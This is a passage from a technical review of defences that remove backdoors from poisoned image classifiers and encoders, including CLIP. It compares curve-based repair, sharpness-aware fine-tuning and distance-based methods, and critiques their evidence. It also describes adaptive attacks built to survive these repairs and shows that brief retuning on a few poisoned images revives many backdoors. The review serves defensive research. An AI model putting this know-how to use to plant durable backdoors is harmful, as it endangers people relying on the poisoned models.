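A simpler experiment would avoid the problem of neuron order by starting from one clean network and training it further twice at the same ordinary learning rate, once on clean data and once on poisoned data. It would then measure clean loss along the straight line between each pair of these three networks. If poisoning creates a barrier in clean loss, the barrier should appear on the two lines that end at the poisoned network but not on the line between the two clean networks.

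## Repair by training a curved path on clean data

Zhao and colleagues developed a repair method called mode connectivity repair. It takes two networks that both contain the backdoor and looks for a clean network along a curve between them, rather than along a straight line.

### Two backdoored networks and one curve

The method has four steps:

1. Take two backdoored networks, $A$ and $B$, with the same architecture.
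2. Make them the fixed ends of a quadratic Bézier curve, the kind that Garipov and colleagues used to connect ordinary networks.
3. Train the bend $M$ on a small set of clean images with ordinary cross-entropy, using a random point on the curve at each step.
4. Keep the network at a point near one end, such as $t = 0.1$.

At $t = 0.1$ the curve is at $0.81A + 0.18M + 0.01B$, so the repaired network is still about four-fifths $A$, the first backdoored network. $B$ adds almost nothing directly and affects the result mainly by influencing where the bend ends up.

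Zhao and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images with a white block in the bottom-right corner and trained pairs of networks on them. They used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, with both VGG and ResNet architectures. They took the clean images for the repair from the test set and measured the outcome on 5,000 other test images:

| Dataset and network | Clean images | Clean accuracy, curve | Clean accuracy, fine-tuning | Attack success, curve | Attack success, fine-tuning |
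|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 2,500 | 88% | 84% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 50 | 63% | 46% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 250 | 77% | 83% | 2.3% | 20% |
| SVHN, ResNet | 2,500 | 96% | 96% | 2.5% | 14% |
| SVHN, ResNet | 250 | 89% | 89% | 4.3% | 63% |
| SVHN, VGG | 50 | 75% | 77% | 22% | 61% |

On CIFAR-10 with the VGG, fine-tuning removed the backdoor about as well as the curve did, but the curve kept higher clean accuracy. The results for the ResNet on SVHN favor the curve much more strongly. With 250 images, both methods kept 89% clean accuracy, but the trigger still worked on 63% of images after fine-tuning and on only 4.3% after the curve.

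The repair also restores the correct labels on triggered images, rather than replacing one wrong label with another. Except near the ends of the curve, the error on triggered images, measured against their correct labels, followed much the same trend as the error on clean images.

These curves are good evidence for the no-barrier reading. The two CIFAR-10 VGGs had clean accuracies of 85% and 87%, and the network at $t = 0.1$ had 88%. Between $t = 0$ and $t = 0.1$, attack success fell from 99.9% to 1.1% with no drop in clean accuracy. The main reservation, as with the straight lines to repaired networks, is that Zhao and colleagues plot error, not loss.

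To check whether random changes to the weights would also repair a backdoored network, Zhao and colleagues made 1,000 copies of one and added noise to each. The copies had low clean accuracy and high attack success, and they conclude that one is unlikely to find a good network by chance.

This control is weaker than it looks because the noise was so large. Its standard deviation for each weight was the difference between the two end networks at that weight, so a typical noisy copy was about as far from the original as the other end network was. The point at $t = 0.1$ is probably several times closer. Some of the noisy networks may also have been too damaged for their attack success to be informative. In the CIFAR-10 ResNet test, adding noise to one of the two networks left it with 10% clean accuracy and 97% attack success, almost the same scores as a network that labelled every image with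 the attacker's class. Noise of the same length as the repair step would be a fairer comparison.

Zhao and colleagues also compared how the networks' losses respond to small changes in the input. On clean images, the responses of networks along the curve were closer to those of the end networks than they were on triggered images. This describes the repair but does little to explain it, since a network that has lost its backdoor has to respond differently to triggered images.

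### One suspect network

When a defender has only one suspect network, as is usual, Zhao and colleagues propose fine-tuning a copy of it on clean images and then training a curve between the original and the copy.

Their own test couldn't show whether the curve helps, because fine-tuning on 2,000 images for 100 passes removed the trigger's effect by itself. On a curve trained with 250 images, the trigger had no effect by $t = 0.25$, but clean accuracy there was lower than at the fine-tuned end, so a defender would have done better to keep the fine-tuned network.

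*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this variant on harder backdoors, using a PreActResNet-18 and 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images. It failed almost completely against the Blended attack, whose trigger is a faint picture of Hello Kitty laid over the whole image. With 5% poisoning, attack success fell only from 99.61% to 99.01%.

This is consistent with the 2020 results, which came from an easier case. When Peng and colleagues tested a small white square with 10% poisoning, much as in the original experiments, the method also worked, leaving 2.0% attack success. Less poisoning can make a backdoor much harder to remove. SIG is an attack that adds a wave pattern to images and leaves their labels correct. After repair, its attack success was 1.3% with 10% poisoning but 95.8% with 5%.

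The method fails against the Blended attack even at 10% poisoning, where attack success fell only from 99.8% to 97.9%. So its success depends on the type of trigger as well as the amount of poisoning.

Peng and colleagues explain the failure by arguing that a network and its fine-tuned copy share a loss basin, so backdoor loss stays low on the whole curve between them. The linear classifier with the trigger weight $v$ behaves this way. Fine-tuning shrank $v$ from 5 to 3.03, so a bend that starts halfway between the two starts at $v \approx 4$. Training on clean images changes $v$ only through a little weight decay, so every point on the curve has $v$ between 3.03 and 5. The trigger works on the frog whenever $v$ is above 2, so it works along the whole curve.

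Under this explanation, the curve fails because its two ends are too similar and clean training doesn't push it away from them. The explanation doesn't require a barrier between backdoored and clean networks. It also suggests that the original version, with two separately trained networks, might do better against Blended, but Peng and colleagues don't report testing it.

### A deliberately misaligned copy

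If the ends of the curve are too similar, one can make them different. Peng and colleagues do this without a second network by reordering the neurons of a copy. Their method, Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity, works as follows:

1. Run the clean images through the suspect network $A$ and record how each neuron responds. In a copy, reorder the neurons of each layer so that the responses match the original's as badly as possible.
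2. Train a Bézier curve from $A$ to this misaligned copy $A'$ on the clean images, for 200 passes.
3. Take the network at $t = 0.4$, which is $0.36A + 0.48M + 0.16A'$.
4. Reorder that network's neurons so that they match those of $A$ as well as possible.
5. Train a second curve from $A$ to the realigned network for another 200 passes, and again take the point at $t = 0.4$.
6. Fine-tune the result for five passes at a very low learning rate, and use it as the new $A$ for the next round. The default is three rounds.

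For the first step, let $x_{i,l}$ be the responses of layer $l$ to image $i$. The method looks for the permutation matrix

$$P'_l = \arg\max_{P} \sum_i \big\| x_{i,l} - P\,x_{i,l} \big\|^2.$$

The realignment in step 4 minimises the corresponding sum for the two networks. The first curve is meant to break the backdoor, and the second to recover clean accuracy. Realignment should make the second easier to train.

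The method is expensive for a repair. Six curves at 200 passes each over 2,500 images come to 3 million image presentations, compared with 5 million for the original training of 100 passes over 50,000 images. It does work, though:

| Dataset and attack | Attack success before | After mode connectivity repair | After the two-stage method | Clean accuracy before | After the two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
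| CIFAR-10, BadNets, 10% poisoned | 93.88% | 2.01% | 1.16% | 91.63% | 90.09% |
| CIFAR-10, Blended, 5% | 99.61% | 99.01% | 10.53% | 93.66% | 90.14% |
| CIFAR-10, Blended, 1% | 94.88% | 93.10% | 12.46% | 93.76% | 91.12% |
| CIFAR-10, SIG, 5% | 95.06% | 95.82% | 2.19% | 93.29% | 90.39% |
| ImageNet100, BadNets, 0.5% | 99.78% | 99.66% | 0.22% | 84.30% | 80.20% |
| ImageNet100, Blended, 0.5% | 94.32% | 94.97% | 12.63% | 84.44% | 76.58% |

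Attack success fell below 15%, the level that Peng and colleagues count as a successful defence, for every attack they tried on CIFAR-10, ImageNet100 (a 100-class subset of ImageNet) and a set of German road signs.

That threshold is fairly generous. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) found that networks never trained on the Blended trigger give the attacker's label to only 2–3% of triggered images, while networks trained with just ten poisoned images do so for 11–16%. If those figures carry over, the repaired CIFAR-10 network, at 10.53%, still has a trace of its backdoor.

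The comparison with mode connectivity repair isn't entirely even either, because that method trained one curve and the two-stage method trained six. A method without a curve can also do as well. On the 5% Blended network, sharpness-aware fine-tuning left 29.59% attack success, but shared adversarial unlearning, which trains against adversarial examples, left only 7.74%, with 90.69% clean accuracy. Both figures are slightly better than the two-stage method's. Shared adversarial unlearning was less dependable elsewhere, and clean accuracy on one CIFAR-10 network fell to 65%.

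### The price in clean accuracy

On the Blended networks, the two-stage method lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.9 on ImageNet100. Some of this drop is unrelated to the backdoor, because when Peng and colleagues ran the method on unpoisoned networks, clean accuracy fell by 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on ImageNet100.

Subtracting those figures gives only a rough estimate of how much accuracy a network loses when its backdoor is removed. In the same tests, mode connectivity repair lowered the accuracy of the unpoisoned CIFAR-10 network by 2.1 points but that of the Blended network by only 0.4. On ImageNet100, it lowered the unpoisoned network's accuracy by 2.9 points and raised the Blended network's by 1.1. There is no obvious reason why repair would harm accuracy less in backdoored networks, so something else probably differed between the runs.

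Xu and colleagues make this kind of comparison more carefully. They train a "twin" of each backdoored network with the same settings and random seed but essentially no poison, then apply the same defence to both. Any accuracy the twin loses is due to the defence itself. The drop was only 0.13 points for ordinary fine-tuning of networks with the small-patch backdoor, but 5.7 points for one of the more aggressive methods.

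Xu and colleagues also found a flaw in BackdoorBench, a widely used collection of attacks and defences. For three attacks, including the image-warping attack WaNet, the benchmark's settings never lower the learning rate, so training ends too early. As a result, three defences that involve fine-tuning seem to improve the network. These defences raised accuracy on unpoisoned WaNet twins by 1.84 points on average, but lowered it by 0.78 points after the researchers corrected the learning-rate schedule.

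Peng and colleagues built their experiments on BackdoorBench, and their method raised a WaNet network's clean accuracy from 90.56% to 92.00%. This gain may be the same effect, although the schedule they describe does lower the learning rate. Xu and colleagues didn't run the two-stage method on their twins, so its effect on clean accuracy under matched conditions is unknown.

### Encoders trained without labels

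A curve can be trained with whatever loss the original network used, so the two-stage method doesn't need labels. Peng and colleagues applied it to image encoders trained with SimCLR, which learns to give similar features to two altered versions of one picture, and to CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. For both, they used two rounds and $t = 0.25$.

The attack on these encoders, BadEncoder, makes triggered images produce features like those of the attacker's class. In the table, the first row measures accuracy by training a simple classifier on the features. The CLIP rows use no further training and let the model choose among class names:

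| Encoder and test images | Attack success before | After mode connectivity repair | After the two-stage method | Accuracy before | After the two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, house numbers | 98.71% | 65.58% | 10.26% | 63.12% | 64.13% |
| CLIP, STL10 | 99.86% | 99.85% | 0.88% | 94.06% | 90.25% |
| CLIP, Pascal VOC | 99.92% | 99.12% | 1.45% | 71.22% | 75.08% |
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 99.39% | 99.10% | 1.28% | 69.95% | 41.59% |

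The repair removes almost all of the backdoor from CLIP, but also much of CLIP's ability to recognise CIFAR-10 images. The defender can't get the 400 million images that CLIP was trained on, so Peng and colleagues repaired it with about 120,000 captioned photographs from MS-COCO. These resemble the images in Pascal VOC, on which accuracy rose, but don't much resemble those in CIFAR-10. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model forgot features that weren't needed for the repair data.

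### The theorem behind the method

Peng and colleagues support the method with a theorem (their Theorem 4.2) about two curves that start at the same network $A$. One leads to $B$ and the other to $C$. Suppose that in every layer $A$'s responses are closer to $B$'s than to $C$'s. Suppose also that $B$ and $C$ have weights of the same overall size in each layer, that the two curves bend by equal amounts, and that the loss and the activation function never change abruptly. Then there are upper bounds on the average loss along the two curves that satisfy

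$$U_{AB} \le U_{AC}.$$

The proof follows the responses through the network. Write the bend as its distance from the midpoint, $\tilde M = M - \tfrac12(A+B)$, and let $h(t)$ be the first layer's response to an input $x$ at point $t$ of the curve. Then

$$\|h(t) - h(0)\| \le t\,\|h(1) - h(0)\| + 2t(1-t)\,\|\tilde M_1\|\,\|x\|,$$

where $\tilde M_1$ is the first-layer part of $\tilde M$. The first term measures how badly the two ends match and the second how far the curve bends. A worse match gives a larger bound, and similar inequalities carry this through the remaining layers to the loss. Since misalignment makes the match worse, Peng and colleagues infer that it helps to raise backdoor loss along the curve.

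However, the theorem only orders upper bounds on the losses, so the curve with the lower bound could still have the higher loss. For example, curves with bounds of 5 and 10 could have losses of 3 and 0.1. The proof applies a worst-case inequality at every layer, so in a deep network the bounds are probably far above the actual losses.

A repair has to raise backdoor loss while keeping clean loss low, but the theorem applies equally to clean and triggered images. Misalignment therefore raises the bound on clean loss too, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge and give as the reason for the second stage. In practice, the difference between the two losses must come from training the bend only on clean images. The theorem doesn't account for how the bend was trained and assumes that both curves bend by the same amount.

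The argument for the second stage has the same problem. It compares the repaired curve with a hypothetical curve that leads to a network with a better-preserved backdoor, and concludes that the repaired curve has a higher upper bound on backdoor loss.

### Another basin, but not a clean one

Peng and colleagues describe the misaligned copy as lying in a distinct loss basin. This may well be true if only straight paths are considered, since a high loss barrier usually separates a network from a reordered copy along the straight line between them. It can even be true when curved paths are allowed. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that in linear networks with invertible weight matrices, some pairs of solutions with no zero-loss path between them become connected when the neurons of one are reordered, so reordering can move a solution to a disconnected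 part of the minimum.

But the copy has the same backdoor as the original, because reordering neurons never changes a network's output. The method doesn't start from a clean basin or aim for one. It would make just as much sense if backdoored and clean networks shared a single basin, so its success isn't evidence for the separate-basin hypothesis.

The second curve, which starts at the backdoored network, is some evidence against the any-path reading. Attack success falls along it while clean accuracy declines only moderately. The evidence is weaker than that from Zhao and colleagues because clean accuracy declines more than it does on their best curves.

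### Damage followed by selective repair

A simpler explanation is that the first stage damages everything the network can do, and clean training then restores only its behaviour on clean inputs. We can illustrate this by giving the linear classifier two hidden neurons that pass on their input unchanged. One detects a frog and has an outgoing weight of −2, and the other detects the trigger and has an outgoing weight of 5. As before, a positive score means "aeroplane", so a plain frog scores −2 and a triggered frog scores 3.

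In the misaligned copy, the two neurons have swapped places. Halfway along the straight line between the original and the copy, both neurons respond half to the frog and half to the trigger, and both have an outgoing weight of 1.5. Now train this halfway network in small steps on clean frogs until a plain frog scores −2 again:

| Network | Score of a plain frog | Added by the trigger | Score of a triggered frog | Label with trigger |
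|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −2 | 5 | 3 | aeroplane |
| Halfway to the swapped copy | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | aeroplane |
| After training on clean frogs | −2 | 1.55 | −0.45 | not aeroplane |

The halfway network misclassifies even the plain frog. Training on clean data fixes that, but it never adjusts the incoming weights from the trigger, because the trigger appears in no clean image. The trigger's effect stays at about 1.5, which is no longer enough to change the label. The exact numbers depend on the weights chosen, but the example works without a separate clean basin, as long as clean data can undo part of the damage.

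Several of the results by Peng and colleagues fit this explanation. The network they take from the first curve usually has a higher loss on clean images as well as triggered ones. Moving $t$ towards 0.5 or adding rounds removes more of the backdoor but also lowers clean accuracy further. The CLIP results fit too, since the model lost a good part of an ordinary skill that the repair data didn't cover. The backdoor was still more fragile than that skill. Attack success on CIFAR-10 fell to about 1%, while accuracy fell by 28 points and remained well above chance.

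A shortage of clean data may explain much of the rise in clean loss on the first curve, which probably doesn't come from an unavoidable barrier. With the full training set, Garipov and colleagues joined independently trained networks by curves with almost constant loss. When Zhao and colleagues trained a curve between two unpoisoned VGGs on 2,500 images, accuracy along it fell by up to 5 points. With 1,000 images, it fell by up to 10.

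Mode connectivity repair with two separately trained networks could work in a similar way. Their neurons are in different orders, so averaging their weights produces a network that performs badly, and training on clean data has to rebuild it. A fine-tuned copy keeps the original's neuron order, so averaging it with the original does little damage and the backdoor survives.

However, damaging a backdoored network and then retraining it doesn't always remove the backdoor. Zhao and colleagues also pruned about 60% of a backdoored VGG's weights and retrained it on 2,500 clean images. Clean accuracy recovered to 88%, but the trigger still worked 43% of the time. They removed the filters that seemed to matter least to the output, which may have spared the ones the trigger used. Averaging misaligned neurons may work better because it affects every neuron, including those the trigger uses.

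To test whether the first curve's geometry matters, one could replace the curve with random noise, added to the backdoored network until its clean loss matched that of the network at $t = 0.4$ before any training. The noisy network would then be trained on the same clean images for the same number of steps, followed by the second stage. If this removed the backdoor equally well at the same clean accuracy, neither the misaligned copy nor the curve would be essential. If the original two-stage method did clearly better, the way it mixes neurons would matter.

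Fine-tuning the plain average of the network and its misaligned copy, without a curve, would also help separate the effect of mixing neurons from that of training a whole path. Researchers could also give a clean network a harmless extra skill, such as reading digits, and leave digits out of the repair data. If the skill disappeared along with the backdoor, that would favour selective restoration. No follow-up from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run any of these tests.

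### Attackers who prepare for the curve

An attacker who expects this defence could try to plant a backdoor that survives it. Zhao and colleagues simulated an attacker who trains two backdoored networks, connects them with a curve, and trains the curve's ends and bend together on poisoned data. The backdoor worked on more than 95% of triggered images everywhere on the attacker's curve.

The defender receives only the two endpoint networks and trains a new curve between them on clean data. With 2,500 images, the network at $t = 0.27$ had 90% clean accuracy and 3.8% attack success. The attack shrank the useful part of the curve from roughly $t = 0.1$–$0.9$ to $0.25$–$0.75$. But ordinary fine-tuning also reduced attack success to 4.1% on these networks, so this backdoor was easy to remove without the curve.

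Peng and colleagues adapted the same idea to attack their own method. Their attacker misaligns a copy of the model, trains a curve between the model and the copy on poisoned data while adjusting both ends, and releases one end. The two-stage method still reduced attack success to between 1.6% and 7.3% for eight attacks on CIFAR-10. The adaptation did not help the attacker with Blended, where attack success was 7.3%, compared with 10.5% without it.

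In both tests, the attacker protected one curve and the defender trained a different one. Peng and colleagues point out that many permutations misalign a network about equally well, and that training on clean data moves the defender's curve away from the region the attacker prepared. A stronger attacker would simulate the whole defence, with many permutations and clean training at each stage, and adjust the released network until the backdoor survived.

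If selective restoration is the right explanation, an attacker could also make the trigger depend on features that the clean task needs, so that restoring those features restores the backdoor. The closest attack to this is Narcissus, which optimises its trigger to resemble the attacker's target class. With 5% poisoning, the two-stage method left Narcissus with 14.48% attack success, the highest figure for any attack on CIFAR-10 and just under the 15% threshold. Narcissus wasn't designed to survive this defence, so a trigger that was might do considerably better.

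## Repair by moving the weights away from the backdoored solution

A defender with only one suspect network can also try to make fine-tuning move the weights further than usual, without using curves. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images hardly moves the weights, because a backdoored network already classifies those images well.

With cross-entropy loss, each image pushes up the score of its correct label with a strength of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives that label. An untrained network with ten classes has $p = 0.1$, so the push is 0.9. For a trained network with $p = 0.999$, the push is 0.001, which is 900 times weaker.

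Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, fine-tuned a backdoored PreActResNet-18. The attacker had added the Blended trigger to 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Fine-tuning for 100 passes on a clean 5% of the training set cut attack success only from 97.71% to 82.22%. In the last convolutional layer, the gradients for all 512 neurons were very small, and they were no larger for the neurons that respond most to the trigger, so fine-tuning did not tend to change those neurons more than the rest.

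In a preprint of the same paper, Zhu and colleagues wrote that the neurons involved in the backdoor "fail to escape the local minimum". In the published abstract, they say only that fine-tuning changes these neurons slightly, which fits the evidence better. Gradients are small in flat regions of the loss surface as well as at the bottom of a basin, so small gradients don't prove that there is a barrier.

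How well fine-tuning removes a backdoor depends a lot on the type of backdoor. In the same experiments, the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 1.70% for BadNets but 93.89% for a low-frequency trigger. Xu and colleagues found that the way the attacker installs the backdoor matters too. After fine-tuning with BackdoorBench's settings, the attack success rate averaged 1.5% on the benchmark's backdoored networks but 36.9% on the networks Xu and colleagues backdoored.

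The learning rate can also determine whether a repair works. Xu and colleagues tested neural attention distillation, which fine-tunes a copy of the network and uses it as a teacher for the original. When they trained the teacher at a rate that left its backdoor intact, the method removed the original network's backdoor in none of 14 cases. When the teacher had lost its backdoor, the method succeeded in 13 of 14.

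### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

Zhu and colleagues get larger gradients by measuring them a short distance away from the current weights. Their method adapts sharpness-aware minimisation, a general training technique that favours weights whose whole neighbourhood has low loss. It solves

$$\min_w \; \max_{\|T_w^{-1}\epsilon\| \le \rho} L_{\text{clean}}(w + \epsilon), \qquad T_w = \text{diag}(|w_1|, \dots, |w_n|).$$

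Here $\epsilon$ is a temporary change to the weights and $\rho$ limits its size. Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the clean loss at the current weights $w$.
2. Step uphill to $w + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon = \rho\, T_w^2 g / \|T_w g\|$.
3. Compute the gradient there.
4. Go back to $w$ and use that second gradient to update it.

Dividing by $\|T_w g\|$ keeps the uphill step from shrinking when $g$ does. Suppose the gradient in one direction is 0.001, the curvature is 10 and the uphill step is 0.1. The gradient at the new point is about 0.001 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.001, a thousand times larger. The weights therefore keep getting large updates even though the clean loss is already low.

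The matrix $T_w$ gives larger weights a larger share of the step. Zhu and colleagues chose this scaling because, in all ten attacks they examined, the neurons that responded most to the trigger also tended to have the largest weights. After the repair, the weights of those neurons had shrunk the most.

The defender had 5% of the training images in each of these tests on a PreActResNet-18:

| Dataset and attack | Attack success before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After sharpness-aware fine-tuning | Clean accuracy before | After sharpness-aware fine-tuning |
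|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 93.79% | 1.70% | 1.63% | 91.82% | 92.21% |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 97.71% | 82.22% | 4.91% | 93.44% | 92.44% |
| CIFAR-10, low-frequency trigger | 99.06% | 93.89% | 3.81% | 93.01% | 91.07% |
| CIFAR-10, average of ten attacks | 95.71% | 38.81% | 2.47% | 91.24% | 92.10% |
| Tiny ImageNet, average of eight attacks | 89.64% | 41.76% | 1.16% | 56.35% | 52.18% |

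The rise in average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes mostly from the networks backdoored by two of the attacks, which had left them at about 84.5%. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the repair lowered clean accuracy by about four points.

These are good results, but they aren't evidence that the method carries a network over a barrier. In the linear classifier with the trigger weight $v$, clean images give no gradient for $v$ even at the end of the uphill step, so sharpness-aware fine-tuning would leave the backdoor exactly where ordinary fine-tuning does. The method can only work if the clean loss curves in some direction that also affects the backdoor, so its success suggests that real backdoors share weights with the ordinary task.

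Later tests have been less consistent. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) tested the method against six attacks on ResNet-18s. The average attack success rate after repair was 2.02% on CIFAR-10 but 34.09% on German road signs, where the BadNets trigger still worked on every image. Karim and colleagues had reported a rate of only 2.84% for BadNets on the same road-sign dataset.

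The results may differ because the method changed the network much less in the later test. Clean accuracy fell by 3.8 points in the earlier test by Karim and colleagues but rose by 0.07 in the later one by Iwahana and colleagues. A defender without the trigger wouldn't easily notice that a repair had been too weak, because a network that has barely changed keeps its clean accuracy.

Karim and colleagues' own method penalises curvature directly. Computing the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at every step would be very slow, so they use the trace of the Fisher information matrix $F$ instead. This is the average squared length of the gradient of the log-probability that the network gives to the correct label. The full objective is

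$$L_{\text{clean}}(w) + \eta_F\, \text{tr}\,F(w) + \frac{\eta_r}{2} \sum_i \bar F_{ii}\,(w_i - \bar w_i)^2,$$

where $\bar w$ is the backdoored network's weights, $\bar F$ is the Fisher matrix computed there on clean images, and $\eta_F$ and $\eta_r$ set the strength of the two penalties. The last term holds a weight near its starting value if clean images depend on it. Weights that matter little to clean images can move more freely.

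On CIFAR-10, the Fisher method lowered attack success by an average of 95.86 points across 14 attacks and clean accuracy by 2.28 points. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning lowered them by 94.29 and 4.53 points in the same tests. On ImageNet, the drops were 95.44 and 2.40 points for the Fisher method and 94.80 and 4.24 points for sharpness-aware fine-tuning. The Fisher method's advantage is therefore mainly in clean accuracy, which the last term protects.

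### Distance-driven detoxification

Both of those methods need the clean loss to respond in some way to the weights that carry the backdoor. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* avoids this by making movement itself the goal. It looks for weights as far as possible from the backdoored ones, as long as the clean loss stays under a cap:

$$\max_w\; d(w_s, \bar w_s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{clean}}(w) \le \epsilon$$

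Here $d$ is a measure of distance, $\epsilon$ is now the cap on the loss, and $w_s$ is a subset of the weights. In practice, fine-tuning starts from the backdoored network, and a parameter $\lambda$ sets the balance between distance and clean performance.

The method measures distance over only a subset of the weights, such as the final layers, because the defender has few clean images. A few thousand images only weakly constrain a whole network, so if the weights in every layer could move freely, the network could satisfy the cap on those images and still do badly on new ones.

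The paper also points out that multiplying all the weights of a fully connected layer by a constant moves them a long way but has little effect on the predictions, because the largest score stays the largest. In the linear classifier, doubling both $w$ and $v$ changes the plain frog's score from −2 to −4 and the triggered frog's from 3 to 6. The clean loss falls from 0.13 to 0.02, and the backdoor gets stronger. An objective that rewards distance therefore needs some protection against rescaling.

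Even without rescaling, distance doesn't say which way to go. Starting from $v = 5$, the values −2 and 12 are equally far away and have the same clean loss:

| $v$ | Distance from start | Clean loss | Score of a triggered frog | Backdoor loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.13 | 3 | 0.05 |
| −2 | 7 | 0.13 | −4 | 4.02 |
| 12 | 7 | 0.13 | 10 | 0.00005 |

Something else has to set the direction. In this example, weight decay would do this by nudging $v$ slightly downwards, after which the distance term keeps pushing it the same way. In a real network, the first steps of fine-tuning can set the direction. This fits the paper's finding that backdoor loss rises when one continues in a straight line from the backdoored weights past the fine-tuned ones.

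Moving the weights away is a reasonable approach because, as the table also shows, backdoor loss starts close to zero, so it can rise a great deal but can hardly fall. The paper reports that the method matches earlier repair methods and often beats them across several datasets and architectures. However, it takes its attacks and their settings from BackdoorBench, and Xu and colleagues found that the benchmark's backdoors differ from their own, so tests on backdoors installed in other ways would be useful.

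### The retuning test

A low attack success rate doesn't show how close the repaired network still is to having a working backdoor. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* measures this by briefly training the network on poisoned data again. This retuning makes five passes over 1,000 images, most of them clean. The number of poisoned images is less than 1% of the number in the original attack, so if the attacker poisoned 2,500 images, the retuning set has fewer than 25.

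Attack success stayed low in networks that had never had a backdoor and in those given true-trigger repair, but not after any other existing method. After adversarial neuron pruning, which removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to changes in their weights, attack success rose back to about 82% on average.

Feature shift tuning did no better, with about 85% regained. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, which is closely related to distance-driven detoxification. The method fine-tunes for ten passes while pushing the weights of the final classification layer away from their backdoored values.

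The researchers interpret the backdoor's quick return as a sign that its features survive in the repaired network. This is plausible, because when Zhu and colleagues plotted the features of a network after ordinary fine-tuning, the triggered images still formed a separate, tight cluster. If the earlier layers still detect the trigger that clearly, changing the last layer may only disconnect it from the attacker's label, and a few poisoned examples are enough to reconnect it.

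But the test measures how far a network is from the point where the trigger works, and this isn't quite the same as whether any trace of the backdoor remains. In the linear classifier, suppose retuning changes only $v$ and trains the triggered frog towards "aeroplane". The label flips when $v$ reaches 2. The number of steps needed to get there from a starting value $v_0$ is proportional to

$$\int_{v_0}^{2} \big(1 + e^{v-2}\big)\, dv = (2 - v_0) + \big(1 - e^{v_0 - 2}\big).$$

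This comes to 1.5 for a network repaired to $v = 1.06$, 2.9 for a clean network at $v = 0$, and 13 for a network that the repair has pushed to $v = -10$. The last network lasts more than four times as long as the clean one, but it still reacts strongly to the trigger, in the opposite direction.

Repair with the true trigger could overcorrect in this way. That may be fine for a defender, but passing the retuning test doesn't prove that a repaired network has become like one that was never poisoned. A closer check would compare how strongly the neurons in the two networks respond to the trigger.

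### Path-aware minimization

Path-aware minimization tries to get the durability of true-trigger repair without the true trigger. It starts with an existing method that reconstructs a likely trigger from the network, adds it to clean images, and keeps their correct labels. It then fine-tunes on these images together with ordinary clean ones, but takes each gradient at a different point from the current weights:

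1. Find the direction from the current weights $w$ back to the backdoored weights $\bar w$.
2. Step a distance $\rho$ in that direction, to $\tilde w = w + \rho\,(\bar w - w)/\|\bar w - w\|$.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at $\tilde w$.
4. Apply that gradient to $w$.

Path-aware minimization is similar in form to sharpness-aware fine-tuning, except that its temporary step goes towards the backdoored network instead of in the direction that raises the clean loss fastest. Connectivity-based fine-tuning also uses points between the new weights and the old ones, but it is meant to raise the loss on cue images there, whereas path-aware minimization lowers the loss on images with correct labels.

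In the linear classifier, if the reconstructed trigger is perfect, ordinary repair stops at $v = 0$, where the triggered frog scores the same as a plain one. With $\rho = 2$, the method computes its gradient at $v + 2$, so it stops only when $v$ reaches −2. On the straight line back to the original backdoored network, the trigger now starts to work when that network makes up 57% of the mixture, compared with 40% after ordinary repair. The method adds a safety margin of $\rho$ whether or not a barrier exists.

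The results are close to those of true-trigger repair. All the networks in the table had 5% poisoning, and the figures average three or four attacks:

| Dataset and network | Attack success before | After path-aware minimization | After retuning | True-trigger repair, after retuning | Clean accuracy before | After path-aware minimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 99.09% | 2.24% | 4.55% | 2.22% | 94.57% | 92.68% |
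| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 99.38% | 1.23% | 4.97% | 3.25% | 94.14% | 92.38% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 96.32% | 1.43% | 4.52% | 2.18% | 89.60% | 87.76% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 97.30% | 0.21% | 0.95% | 0.50% | 78.83% | 75.56% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 98.63% | 1.56% | 7.48% | 0.88% | 73.10% | 68.23% |

The results are weakest on Tiny ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by almost five points, and the success rate of the attack whose hidden trigger differs from image to image rose back to 14.26% after retuning.

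The stepped-back gradient seems to make the repair durable. Fine-tuning with reconstructed triggers but without the backward step gives low attack success at first, then fails the retuning test. On CIFAR-10, a larger $\rho$ made networks more resistant to retuning and slightly less accurate, but little changed once $\rho$ passed 0.3. It is less clear that the step has to point towards the backdoored weights. A useful control would keep the reconstructed triggers and step length the same but take steps in random directions, or in the uphill direction that Zhu and colleagues use.

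The method depends heavily on reconstructed triggers, and the researchers acknowledge that current reconstruction methods can't recover all of a backdoor's features. If the reconstruction misses the real trigger completely, the extra margin protects against the wrong pattern.

The defender also has to choose $\rho$, which was 0.5 for two of the attacks in the CIFAR-10 tests and 0.9 for the other two. A real defender wouldn't know which attack they were facing. The researchers suggest choosing $\rho$ so that clean accuracy stays above a set level, such as 92%. This is practical, but high clean accuracy doesn't show that the backdoor is gone.

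### Whether distance itself removes the backdoor

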